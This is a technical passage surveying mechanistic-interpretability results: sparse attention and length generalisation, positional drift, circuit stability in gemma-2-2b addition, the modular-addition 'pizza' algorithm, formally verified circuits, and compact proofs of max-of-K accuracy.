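The logarithm in the margin formula comes from softmax, which gives every token at least some weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace it with α-entmax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero:

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha-1)s_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

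The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, and the threshold $\tau$ is chosen so that the weights add up to 1. The parameter $\alpha$ is greater than 1. The function approaches softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and larger values of $\alpha$ produce more zeros.

The margin condition follows in two steps. If the right token has all the weight, then $(\alpha-1)s_* - \tau = 1$, which fixes the threshold at $\tau = (\alpha-1)s_* - 1$. A competitor gets zero weight if $(\alpha-1)s_j$ is no higher than this threshold, which means

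$$s_* - s_j \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha-1}$$

The required margin doesn't depend on the number of tokens, because competitors below the threshold contribute nothing, however many there are. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the value in their experiments, a margin of 2 gives the right token all the attention at any length. With $n$ tokens, softmax needs a margin of $\ln(n-1)$ to give it even half.

If the idealised max-of-K head used 1.5-entmax with the same slope, a gap of 2 would give a margin of 2.47, which meets the margin condition, so the head would be right at every length. A gap of 1 would give a margin of only 1.24, which does not meet the condition, so the competitors would keep some weight. Solving for the threshold shows that the head would then get the hardest kind of sequence right up to a length of 63 numbers, compared with 4 for softmax.

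A trained model may fail to meet this requirement. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small transformers to look up values by their keys in sequences of 64 tokens, then tested them on much longer sequences. ASEntmax, the adaptive version, also learns to rescale each head's scores according to length and content.

| Attention function | 64 times the training length | 256 times | 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|
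| Softmax | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| 1.5-entmax | 92.7% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| ASEntmax | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Fixed entmax did worse than softmax at 64 and 256 times the training length, despite its better margin condition. Vasylenko and colleagues suggest that fixed entmax becomes too sparse or too diffuse at extreme lengths. Exact zeros are also a risk, because the right token gets no weight if a wrong token's score is higher by $1/(\alpha-1)$. On a sorting task, every method they tested, including ASEntmax, scored zero at eight times the training length.

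Softmax can also avoid the length limit if its scores grow with input length. Multiplying every score by $c \ln n$ turns $e^{-m}$ into $n^{-cm}$, so the competitors' combined weight relative to the right token is at most $(n-1)n^{-cm}$, which stays below 1 at every length if $cm$ is at least 1. The dispersion theorem doesn't rule this out, because the scaled scores are no longer bounded. Scalable-Softmax, another method in the comparison, uses this kind of scaling and reached 26.7% at 1,024 times the training length. Anyone making a claim about a head therefore has to specify which attention function the head uses and whether any scaling depends on length.

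### Position as a separate limit

All these calculations assume that a token's score doesn't depend on its position. Positional encoding, which represents the order of tokens in a transformer, can also limit sequence length. A table of position vectors, as in the max-of-K models, has no entries past its last position. Some of its rows may also be poorly trained. Mohsin and colleagues cite a large web-text dataset in which fewer than 20% of training pairs involve distances in the upper half of a 2,048-token window. Rare distances contribute little to training, so the weights that handle them may stay close to their starting values.

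Other schemes are defined at every position but can change the ranking of tokens as the sequence grows. Liu and colleagues analyse a one-head model in which the positional signal is proportional to the position. The score between a token at position $i$ and one at position $j$ then includes a term proportional to $i \times j$. If its coefficient is positive, late positions eventually get the highest scores even when they contain nothing useful, while a negative coefficient eventually gives early positions the highest scores, so an old "write" scores above the latest one. The model can work at every length only if the coefficient is exactly zero, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

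They observed such a drift in a model trained on sequences of length 500. On a sequence of length 834 with two writes near the start, attention from early positions correctly went to the latest write, but attention from positions near the end went entirely to recent tokens that carried no information. The attention stayed sharp but moved to the wrong place, which is the opposite of dilution. A wider content margin would only have delayed the error.

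ALiBi, a common position encoding scheme, subtracts a fixed amount from the attention score for each position of distance. If a head with the max-of-K slope subtracted 0.1 per position, a 50 would no longer score higher than a 49 at the last position once the 50 was 13 positions away. The margin would then depend on the maximum's position as well as its value, so the stated domain would have to limit how far the maximum can be from the last position.

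Position may matter even at length 4. The positional part of the max-of-4 attention scores has an average magnitude of 0.31, and for a given query token it sums to zero over the four positions. If it lowers the maximum's score by 0.31, it raises the other three scores by about 0.10 on average. For a gap of 1, this reduces the margin from 1.24 to about 0.82. The idealised head can then outweigh only two copies of the smaller number, so it gets some orderings of [50, 49, 49, 49] wrong. Zeroing the positional part barely changes average accuracy, but its effect must be accounted for in a claim about every sequence.

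### From tested lengths to longer ones

Running a model on every sequence soon becomes impossible as length grows, so it would help to know when success on short inputs guarantees success on longer ones. For the idealised head there is an exact answer. Suppose its slope $b$ is unknown, but a researcher has checked that it answers every sequence of length $L$ correctly. Those sequences include the hardest kind with a gap of 1, so $e^b$ must be greater than $L-1$. For a gap of $g$, the head can outweigh fewer than $e^{bg}$ copies, and $e^{bg}$ is greater than $(L-1)^g$. It is therefore right on every sequence of length $n$ whose numbers other than the maximum are at least $g$ below it, provided that

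$$n-1 \;\le\; (L-1)^g$$

Perfect accuracy at length 4 guarantees a right answer up to length 10 for a gap of 2, and up to length 28 for a gap of 3. For a gap of 1, it guarantees nothing beyond length 4. To cover sequences of 101 numbers with a gap of at least 2, the researcher needs to test only up to length 11.

The test has to include the hardest sequences. At length 11, these have the critical form of a maximum and ten copies of the number just below it. A random sequence has this form with a probability of about 1 in $10^{17}$, so random sampling would almost certainly not find one. But there are only 693 of them, so anyone who knows the mechanism can list them all.

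The guarantee assumes that the head has a constant slope, copies symmetrically and is unaffected by position, and the evidence for each of these properties has to come from the weights. Without them, a model could pass every test at length 11 and do something different at length 12. In the models covered by the dispersion theorem, no finite training length is enough to ensure correct behavior at all greater lengths, because a fixed softmax head with bounded scores fails on some input once the sequence is long enough.

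Training on longer sequences is also not enough if they are all of one kind. In the flip-flop task, errors appeared when the mix of instructions changed, even though the length stayed the same. Training on a mixture of sparse and dense sequences worked far better than any change to the architecture or training method that Liu and colleagues tried, but only 6 of 25 models trained on the mixture made no detected errors.

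### Whether the circuit stays the same

Extending a result to longer inputs assumes that the model uses the same circuit on them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this assumption on gemma-2-2b. The task was to add two numbers of one to eight digits each, after three solved examples. Sun divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, with 3-digit plus 5-digit problems in a different group from 5-digit plus 3-digit problems.

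For each group, Sun estimated how much each of the model's more than 79,000 connections between components matters by measuring the change in performance when patching disrupts it. Sun then ranked the connections by importance within each group. The correlation between two groups' rankings measures how similar their circuits are, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Linking groups with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families. One contained problems with equally long operands, and another contained problems whose operands differ by one digit. The remaining families were problems with a longer first operand, problems with a longer second operand, and problems with a single-digit second operand. If a model treats $a+b$ and $b+a$ alike, problems with a longer first operand should be in the same family as those with a longer second operand.

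Accuracy also changed between families. Sun tested 1,000 problems in each group.

| Digits in first operand | Digits in second operand | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 47% |
| 6 | 2 | 70% |
| 6 | 6 | 67% |
| 6 | 7 | 22% |
| 7 | 7 | 48% |
| 8 | 8 | 22% |

Adding one digit to the second operand of a 6-digit problem cuts accuracy from 67% to 22%, but adding a digit to both operands cuts it only to 48%. A claim about the model's addition circuit therefore has to include the number of digits in each operand, not just a single maximum length.

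The number of families depends on the correlation threshold. At 0.4 all 64 groups belong to one family, which suggests that they share some important components, and near 1 each group is its own family. Most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79, so 0.6 lies in the range where a small change in the threshold affects the count most. A plot of the circuits that doesn't use the threshold shows similar clusters.

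The measure also compares which connections matter, not what they compute, so Sun's method would count two groups as using different circuits even if they carried out the same procedure with different components. The match between circuit families and accuracy is a correlation in one model on one task, and it doesn't show that switching circuits causes the errors. The correlation is still good evidence against assuming that an addition circuit found on 2-digit problems also handles 7-digit ones.

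## Ranges of token values and activations

Even when every input has the same length, a procedure can work for some values and fail for others. The values may be tokens, such as the numbers in a max-of-4 sequence, or continuous quantities, such as the brightness of a pixel or the activity of a neuron. A researcher can often list the exceptions among tokens, but continuous values are too numerous to list, so a claim about all of them needs a proof.

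### Copying small numbers

With the average threshold of 6.6, a max-of-4 model fails the strict copying test on the seven tokens from 0 to 6. The model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely fails it on tokens 0 to 5.

The seven tokens whose rows fail the test make up 10.9% of the vocabulary, but the failure affects a much smaller share of sequences. The head gives most of its attention to the largest token, so that token's row matters most. That row fails only if the largest token is 6 or less, so all four tokens must be 6 or less. There are $7^4 = 2{,}401$ such sequences, about 0.014% of the total.

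The training data probably explains why small numbers are the exceptions. Of 384,000 random sequences, about 11,800 have a maximum of 50 and only about 25 have a maximum of 6. Most training runs would not include [0, 0, 0, 0].

Restricting the domain to small numbers changes the conclusion about the same model. The table describes a hypothetical model that has the average accuracy of 0.9992 and fails the copying test on tokens 0 to 6. The last column gives the model's accuracy on the smaller domain if as many of its errors as possible fell there.

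| Numbers allowed | Possible sequences | Share whose maximum fails the copying test | Lowest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 16,777,216 | 0.014% | 99.92% |
| 0 to 31 | 1,048,576 | 0.23% | 98.7% |
| 0 to 15 | 65,536 | 3.7% | 79.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 10,000 | 24% | 0% |
| 0 to 6 | 2,401 | 100% | 0% |

Even if a model got all 2,401 of the smallest sequences wrong, they would account for less than a fifth of its errors. The overall accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate for a user who enters only single digits.

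The proofs by Gross and colleagues can give more information about accuracy for a user whose inputs follow a different distribution, because they bound accuracy on separate groups of inputs and then combine the bounds. The new distribution changes only the weight of each group. The combined bound may still be poor if the distribution favours groups for which the proof gives weak bounds.

A failed copying test doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The test compares entries within one row of the OV table, while the model's logits also include the rows of other attended tokens, the direct path and small positional effects. Suppose the entry for 5 in row 3 is higher than the entry for 3 by 1. On [3, 3, 3, 3] the head's output is essentially that row, so it adds about 1 more to the logit for 5 than to the logit for 3. But the direct path's entries have an average size of about 2.5, so they can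 reverse that difference.

Whether the direct path does reverse it depends on the model. In the closely examined model, the direct path slightly favours the query token, which helps on this sequence because the query token is 3, but it also has a general bias towards large numbers, which hurts. On [0, 1, 2, 3], the idealised head gives the 3 only 71% of the attention and most of the rest goes to the 2, so row 2 could also help or hurt. The published averages don't settle any of these cases, but running a model on all 2,401 sequences would, and it would take almost no compute. The head can copy correctly on a different domain from the one on which the model answers correctly, so a researcher should state the two domains separately.

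### Addition modulo 59

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, study small transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, which means subtracting 59 from any total of 59 or more. Each model has one layer, including an MLP, and gives fixed, equal attention to the two numbers. The trained models answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, but one part of their procedure contributes almost nothing on certain inputs.

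The models use a procedure that researchers call the "pizza" algorithm. It arranges the numbers around a circle, in a different order for each of a few key frequencies $k$. With $\omega = 2\pi k/59$, it works as follows for numbers $a$ and $b$:

1. The embedding and the attention heads represent $a$ as the point $(\cos \omega a, \sin \omega a)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. Attention averages the two points. The average is $\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)$ times the point at angle $\omega(a+b)/2$.
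3. The MLP doubles that angle to $\omega(a+b)$, which it does by approximately computing an integral.
4. The final layer compares the result with the point for each possible answer $c$.

The contribution of frequency $k$ to the logit for $c$ is then proportional to

$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

The second factor reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The first factor is the same for every $c$ and scales the whole contribution. When $\omega(a-b)$ is close to $\pi$, the points for $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their average is close to the centre, so the frequency adds almost nothing to any logit.

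The main model that Yip and colleagues analyse has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For the pair 50 and 23, the sum is 73 and the correct answer is 14. The two numbers differ by 27, which is one of the two worst differences for frequency 12.

| Frequency | Strength for 50 and 23 | Differences $a-b$ (modulo 59) at which it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.03 | 27 and 32 |
| 18 | 0.73 | 18 and 41 |
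| 21 | 0.34 | 7 and 52 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 4 and 55 |

At frequency 12 the two points are 177° apart, so this frequency alone would score 14 only about 0.00015 above the next-highest answers. The other frequencies are weakest for pairs with other differences, so they can compensate. If all four had equal weight, the total score would be 2.08 for 14 and 1.64 for the next-highest answers, 11 and 17. This lead of 0.44 is comfortable but much smaller than the 2.11 for a pair of equal numbers, where every frequency has full strength.

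In exact arithmetic, the pizza algorithm would always give the right answer. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, and because 59 is odd, no frequency's strength ever falls exactly to zero. But a trained network only approximates the algorithm, so when the margin is narrow, small errors can make a wrong answer score highest.

The models also have a second way to fill the gap. A typical neuron responds mainly to one frequency and more weakly to twice that frequency, such as 24 for a neuron whose main frequency is 12. (Twice 22 is 44, which is equivalent to 15 because cosine is symmetric.) Yip and colleagues calculate that this weaker response adds a term proportional to

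$$-\cos\big(\omega(a-b)\big)\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 50 and 23 at frequency 12, the first part of this term is 0.999, so the doubled frequency supports the right answer at nearly full strength on exactly the pairs where the main frequency is weak. For equal numbers, the first part is −1, which reduces support for the right answer where the main frequency is strong. If the doubled term were a third as large as the main one, the combined strength would stay between 0.33 and 0.71 instead of ranging from nearly 0 to 1.

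The doubled frequencies explain why the pizza formula accounts for less of the variance in the main model's logits (86%) than a simpler formula without the factor $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$ (98%). Yip and colleagues split the MLP's activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, into half the input plus half its absolute value. For the absolute-value part alone, the pizza formula accounts for 99% of the variance and the simpler one for 85%. The pizza formula therefore describes that part accurately, but it omits the signal that the doubled frequencies add to the final logits.

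A claim that frequency 12 determines the model's answer would have to exclude pairs whose difference is near 27 or 32. Other checkpoints would need other exclusions. Most of the 151 models the team trained have three to five key frequencies, which vary between models. The pizza account also assumes that each neuron has the same main frequency in its input and its output. In 100 of the models, this held for every neuron except those dominated by a constant term.

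### Circuits that hold throughout a region

A researcher can check all 3,481 pairs of numbers, but not every possible image. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses proofs to find circuits that match a network throughout a continuous region. The region consists of balls around chosen examples. In the experiments, the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image contains every image that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in each input value.

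They define two kinds of guarantee. Let $f_G$ be the full network, $f_C$ the circuit, $\bar{C}$ everything outside the circuit, $Z$ the union of the balls and $\delta$ the tolerance. A circuit is input-robust if

$$\|f_C(z \mid \bar{C}=\alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Here $\alpha$ is a set of replacement values, such as zeros, for the parts outside the circuit. These values stay the same for every input.

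A circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen example $x$,

$$\|f_C(x \mid \bar{C}=\alpha) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in H_{\bar{C}}(Z)$$

where $H_{\bar{C}}(Z)$ contains all the activations that $\bar{C}$ can have when the full network runs on an input from $Z$. Now the input stays the same, and the replacement values vary.

Suppose a network with two neurons computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and the proposed circuit contains only the first neuron. At $x = 0.9$ the second neuron is inactive, so the circuit matches the network exactly. But the ball of radius 0.2 around 0.9 includes 1.1, where the network outputs 1.2 and the circuit outputs 1.1. The circuit is therefore input-robust on this ball at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05, although testing only at 0.9 would find no error.

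Around $x = 3$, only one of the two guarantees holds. On the ball from 2.8 to 3.2, the second neuron's activity ranges from 1.8 to 2.2. Replacing it with zero causes an error of up to 2.2, so the circuit is far from input-robust. Replacing it with any value it can have on the ball changes the output at 3 by at most 0.2, so the circuit is patching-robust at that tolerance. A circuit can therefore be patching-robust even if it omits a neuron that contributes a lot to the output, as long as that contribution stays nearly constant within the region.

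A circuit can also satisfy both guarantees at once, with the input and the replacement values varying independently. When the replacement values are zeros, adding a component to a good circuit can ruin it, for instance if the component's effect normally cancels that of another component outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues show that this cannot happen under the combined guarantee, provided that the region for replacement values contains the region for inputs and that any mixture of reachable activations is itself reachable. The second condition is strong, since activations in different parts of a network usually depend on one another.

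### Giving a circuit to a verifier

Hadad and colleagues prove these guarantees with α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and an unwanted condition on the outputs. It tries either to prove that no input in the region produces an output meeting that condition or to find one that does. It may run out of time before doing either, because the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

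A verifier normally examines one network, whereas input-robustness compares two, the full network and the circuit. The solution is to join them into one larger network, an arrangement that Hadad and colleagues call a siamese encoding:

1. Copy the circuit and place the copy beside the full network.
2. Feed the same input to both.
3. In the copy, fix everything outside the circuit to its replacement values.
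4. Output both sets of logits.
5. Ask the verifier whether any input in the balls makes the two differ by more than $\delta$.

In the two-neuron example, the joined network would output both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The shared input matters because a verifier that treated the network and the circuit separately could compare the network's highest output with the circuit's lowest, even if those outputs came from different inputs.

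For patching-robustness, the joined network has two inputs. The full network runs on $z$, which ranges over the ball. Its activations are fed to the parts of the copy outside the circuit, while the circuit runs on the fixed example $x$. The verifier compares the copy's output with the full network's known output on $x$.

### How often circuits found by sampling fail

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small vision networks. One recognises handwritten digits (MNIST), one everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and one German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet). Circuits were built from neurons in the MNIST network and from convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, in the other three.

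For each network, they drew at least 100 batches of three test images and searched for one circuit per batch. In the classification tasks, the three images came from the same class and the network had classified all of them correctly. The search started from the full network and worked backwards from the last layers, removing each part if the remaining circuit still passed a test. In the sampling version, the circuit had to match the network within the tolerance on the three images. In the provable version, the verifier had to confirm a match throughout the three balls. Both versions replaced removed parts with zeros.

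The next table gives the average results. Its last column shows the sampled circuits that were not input-robust when the verifier checked them afterwards.

| Network (parts) | Radius | Tolerance | Size of sampled circuit | Size of proved circuit | Time for proved circuit | Sampled circuits that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (34) | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 (72) | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 54% |
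| GTSRB (48) | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 72% |
| TaxiNet (8) | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 91% |

The sampling search took less than a second per circuit. The failure rates exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so a few extra parts are often enough to extend a match from three points to three balls. On MNIST, the average proved circuit contains about four neurons that the sampled circuit lacks, and omits about one that the sampled circuit has.

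Larger balls require larger circuits, so a compact circuit is partly the result of a narrow domain. Increasing the MNIST radius from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of a proved circuit from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, most of the network, and raised the failure rate of sampled circuits from 54% to 100%. On TaxiNet, the average proved circuit included 7.9 of the 8 filters at a radius of 0.01.

A looser tolerance doesn't necessarily make sampled circuits more reliable, because it also lets the search remove more parts. On MNIST, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 3.0 reduced the failure rate from 84% to 66%. On TaxiNet, raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the failure rate from 68% to 94%.

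For patching-robustness, the team compared proved circuits with circuits found by replacing the removed parts with zeros or with their average activity.

| Network | Radius | Tolerance | Size with zeros (failed) | Size with averages (failed) | Size of proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0 (42%) | 19.2 (44%) | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1 (54%) | 64.1 (67%) | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
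| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.6 (62%) | 33.4 (60%) | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8 (43%) | 5.4 (37%) | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

The CIFAR-10 failure rates are the least certain because they exclude 31% of cases due to time limits. On MNIST, the proved circuits are smaller than those found with either simpler method. The two-neuron example suggests this is because replacement values from a small ball around an image preserve most of what the removed neurons contribute on that image, while zeros and averages erase it. At a radius of 0.005, the proved MNIST circuits shrink further, to 11.3 neurons.

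### What the balls leave uncovered

The classification guarantees in these tables cover only the logit of the correct class. A circuit's logit for "7" can stay within 2 of the network's while its logit for "1" rises enough to change the answer. Hadad and colleagues tried two other criteria on MNIST, with the same radius of 0.01. Requiring every logit to match within 4 increased the average size of the proved circuits from 15.8 to 28.1 neurons. Requiring only that the correct class keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up reduced the average to 12.0, and 27% of sampled circuits failed that test.

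Balls also cover very little of what people would call the same kind of image. Moving a handwritten 7 one pixel to the left turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black, so the new image is far outside a ball of radius 0.01 around the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a ball fills less than one part in $10^{1300}$ of the space of possible MNIST images. Most of the space outside the ball is meaningless noise, but it also contains nearly every other handwritten 7.

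The networks had correctly classified every image used as the centre of a ball, so the experiments don't show which circuits operate when a network makes a mistake. Each batch also has its own circuit, so a hundred successful proofs don't establish that any single circuit recognises the digit 7. A researcher could verify one circuit on balls around many different 7s, but the proofs still wouldn't cover the inputs between the balls.

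## How a compact proof covers every max-of-K input

Unlike the set of possible images, the max-of-4 domain is small enough to list, so a proof can divide all of it into cases. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proofs. One runs the model on every sequence, and the others cover many sequences at once. The proofs that need less computation guarantee lower accuracies.

### One argument for all weights, one computation per model

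All 102 theorems are average claims, with accuracy as the score and every sequence equally likely:

$$\frac{1}{64^4}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\big[M(t)=\max t\big]\;\ge\; b$$

Here $t$ is a sequence, and the bracket equals 1 if the model's answer $M(t)$ is the maximum and 0 otherwise.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation $C$, a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a general argument $Q$, which shows that for any weights in this architecture, this number is no higher than the model's accuracy. Running $C$ on a checkpoint's weights therefore gives the bound $b$ for that checkpoint. Jason Gross, who led the work, said in the podcast episode *40* (Filan, 2025) that the team wrote the computations in PyTorch and the general arguments on paper.

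Since $Q$ has to hold for any weights, it cannot assume that the model has learned to find the maximum. For the broken model that always outputs 0, $C$ must return 0.00000006 or less. Knowing the mechanism helps in designing $C$. A computation built around attention to large tokens returns a high number for a model that works that way and a low number for one that doesn't. A wrong explanation therefore gives a weak bound, but the bound is still valid.

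The general arguments concern exact real numbers, but computers round every result. Gross and colleagues leave to future work a proof that rounding makes little difference.

In the rest of this section, $v$ is the vocabulary size (64), $k$ is the sequence length (4) and $d$ is the width of the model's vectors (32). The order of a computation, such as $v^3k^2$, describes how its work grows with these three numbers, ignoring constant factors.

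### Running every sequence

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16,777,216 sequences and counts the correct answers. Here $C$ returns the accuracy itself, so the general argument takes one line. The bound averages 0.9992 over the 151 models, and no valid proof can give a higher average.

Running the model on every sequence takes work of order $v^{k+1}kd$, because there are $v^k$ sequences and each takes work of order $vkd$. The sequence length and the range of values only set the limits of the loop, and the method doesn't use attention margins. Each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of runs by 64, so this method is infeasible for much longer inputs.

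At the other extreme, a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the theorem. Its bound is valid and vacuous.

### Pessimal ablation

The proofs between these extremes keep the parts of the model that the explanation covers and replace the rest with worst-case values. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, in contrast to ordinary ablation, which uses a neutral value such as zero.

The positional part of the attention scores can still decide close cases, so a proof puts each group of tokens in the order that most favours the wrong answer.

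A worst case may also combine values that never occur together. A proof might use token 47's attention score and token 12's effect on the logits for the same competitor, even though no token has both. The bound is still valid because the model does at least as well on every real sequence in the group as it would in this imaginary case. If the model would answer the imaginary case correctly, it answers every real sequence in the group correctly. Otherwise, the proof counts the whole group as wrong, even if the model gets most of it right.

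### Pure sequences

The cubic proof cuts the number of cases by considering only sequences with few distinct tokens. A pure sequence contains at most three: the maximum, the query token in the last position, and one other token smaller than the maximum. The sequence [12, 50, 7, 31] isn't pure, because it contains two tokens besides the maximum and the query token. Replacing either one with the other gives two pure sequences, [12, 50, 12, 31] and [7, 50, 7, 31]. Apart from a small positional effect, if the model outputs 50 on both, it must also output 50 on the original.

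To see why, take a wrong answer $r$ and subtract the logit of the true maximum $m$ from the logit of $r$. The model is right if this difference, the rival's lead, is negative for every $r$. The lead is a sum of three contributions:

1. The direct path, which depends on the query token and is the same for the original and both pure sequences.
2. The positional part of the OV circuit. Its contribution is an average over positions, weighted by attention, so it cannot exceed its value at the worst position. The proof uses that value.
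3. The token part of the OV circuit, which depends on the tokens the head attends to.

Only the third contribution needs a new argument. Let $s_x$ be the attention score of token $x$, and let $\phi_x$ be the entry for $r$ in row $x$ of the OV table minus the entry for $m$. Call the first three positions free where they don't hold the maximum. If $w_j$ is the exponential of the positional score at position $j$, the third contribution is

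$$S=\frac{A+\sum_{j\ \text{free}} w_j e^{s_{t_j}}\phi_{t_j}}{B+\sum_{j\ \text{free}} w_j e^{s_{t_j}}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ collect the terms for the query token and the copies of the maximum. Filling every free position with the same token $x$ gives the pure version,

$$S_x=\frac{A+We^{s_x}\phi_x}{B+We^{s_x}}$$

where $W$ is the sum of the $w_j$ over the free positions. Call its numerator $N_x$ and its denominator $Z_x$. Splitting $A$ and $B$ among the free positions in proportion to $w_j$ turns the first formula into

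$$S=\frac{\sum_j (w_j/W)\,N_{t_j}}{\sum_j (w_j/W)\,Z_{t_j}}=\frac{\sum_j (w_j/W)\,Z_{t_j}\,S_{t_j}}{\sum_j (w_j/W)\,Z_{t_j}}$$

This is a weighted average of the pure results, with positive weights. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so if the rival's lead is negative on every pure version, it is also negative on the original. Gross and colleagues reach the same result by changing tokens one pair at a time, and call it the convexity of softmax.

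A numerical example uses the idealised head, with a slope of 1.236 and a copying gap of 21.68, and the wrong answer 49 on [49, 48, 50, 47].

| Sequence | Lead of 49 over 50 |
|---|---|
| [49, 49, 50, 47] | −5.7 |
| [48, 48, 50, 47] | −18.2 |
| [49, 48, 50, 47] | −11.0 |

The mixed sequence falls between the two pure ones.

A simpler argument would use only the fact that softmax makes attention weights positive and add up to 1. In the worst case, all the attention would go to a wrong token, so the bound would be 0%. The cubic proof avoids this by using the model's real attention scores for each pure sequence, which keeps the advantage that the QK circuit gives the maximum.

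### Token order and counting

Three tokens can fill the first three positions in up to six orders, and the number of orders grows quickly with length. The proof needs only the two extreme orders. In one, the copies of the maximum occupy the positions with the lowest positional attention scores, and in the other they occupy those with the highest. Gross and colleagues prove that no other order is worse than both.

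The first order usually gives the worse result, because it takes attention away from the maximum. Occasionally a competitor contributes more to the right answer than the maximum does, and then the second order can be worse. The computation evaluates both orders and keeps the worse result.

The computation also combines the wrong answers into a single worst case instead of checking each one separately. It adds the worst contribution from the direct path to the worst contribution from each attended token, even if those contributions favour different wrong answers. For example, the direct path might favour 63 while the attended tokens favour 49. This reduces the work but makes the check slightly too strict.

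The cases are now few enough to list. Each consists of a maximum, a query token, a competitor and the number of copies of that competitor in the first three positions. For four-number sequences there are 178,816 cases, about 1% as many as there are sequences. Checking them all takes on the order of $v^3k^2$ operations, because there are three tokens to choose, up to $k$ copies of the competitor, and a softmax over $k$ positions for each case.

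The computation turns passed cases into a count of sequences. Suppose the maximum is 50, the query token is 31, and the first three positions hold one 50 and two smaller numbers. Each smaller number has 50 possible values and the 50 can be in any of three positions, so this group has $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ sequences. If every competitor except 49 passes, the proof counts $3 \times 49^2 = 7{,}203$ sequences as correct. It does not count any of the 297 sequences that contain a 49, including [49, 3, 50, 31], although the model may fail only on the three orderings of two 49s and a 50.

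The average bound is 0.953, with a standard deviation between models of 0.009. For a typical model, the proof therefore leaves out about 787,000 sequences, although the model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Numbers close to the maximum could explain most of the difference. If the number just below the maximum failed the check whenever the maximum appeared only once, the proof would leave out every such sequence with that number among the first three positions. These 756,063 sequences make up 4.5% of the domain, compared with the 4.7% actually left out. The published results don't list the sequences each proof leaves out, so this is only a plausible account.

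Length affects this proof through the number of competing copies, which is at most three here. The margin affects it through the attention scores, which determine how much weight each competitor takes from the maximum. The proof handles the range of values one token at a time, so if the model copies the numbers from 0 to 6 poorly, the proof doesn't cover the few sequences with a maximum in that range, but there is little effect on the others.

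Gross told Filan that the proof needs only one insight from the explanation, which is that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token while everything else acts as an error term. The proof doesn't depend on why the maximum gets the attention, because the computation looks up the score of every competing token for every query token.

### Grouping everything below a gap

Gross described to Filan a way of finding shorter proofs by first limiting the amount of work. A cubic limit allows a separate case for each combination of three tokens. A quadratic limit allows separate cases only for pairs of tokens, so the proof can no longer examine each competitor separately for every maximum and query token.

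For each maximum, query token and number of competitors, each sub-cubic proof uses a gap $g$ and covers only sequences in which every number other than the maximum is at least $g$ below it. It then replaces all the competitors with copies of one imaginary token, which has the highest attention score and the most harmful OV row among the tokens the gap allows. With a maximum of 50 and a gap of 3, the score would probably come from 47, but the row could come from any number up to 47.

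This leaves 6,301 cases. If a case passes, the model is right on every sequence in its group. The proof counts sequences with a number inside the gap as wrong.

The proof can succeed under these harsh assumptions because of the gap. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, attending to the maximum usually puts its logit at least 7 above every other logit, while attending to a wrong token can favour a wrong answer by about 43. The head must therefore give the competitors much less attention than the maximum, and the gap determines how much less it gives them. The table multiplies 43 by the ratio of the competitors' attention to the maximum's, assuming that the score rises by 1.2 per unit of token value.

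| Gap | Harm from one competitor | Harm from three competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 39 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.1 |

The harm has to stay below 7. One competitor needs a gap of 2, and three need a gap of 3, before the direct path and positional effects are added. In general, the margin has to exceed

$$\ln(k-1)+\ln\frac{43}{7}$$

when the maximum appears once. The first term is the same one that appears in the margin formula for a single attention head, and it carries the effect of length. The second term carries the effect of the token values, because 43 and 7 come from the OV table.

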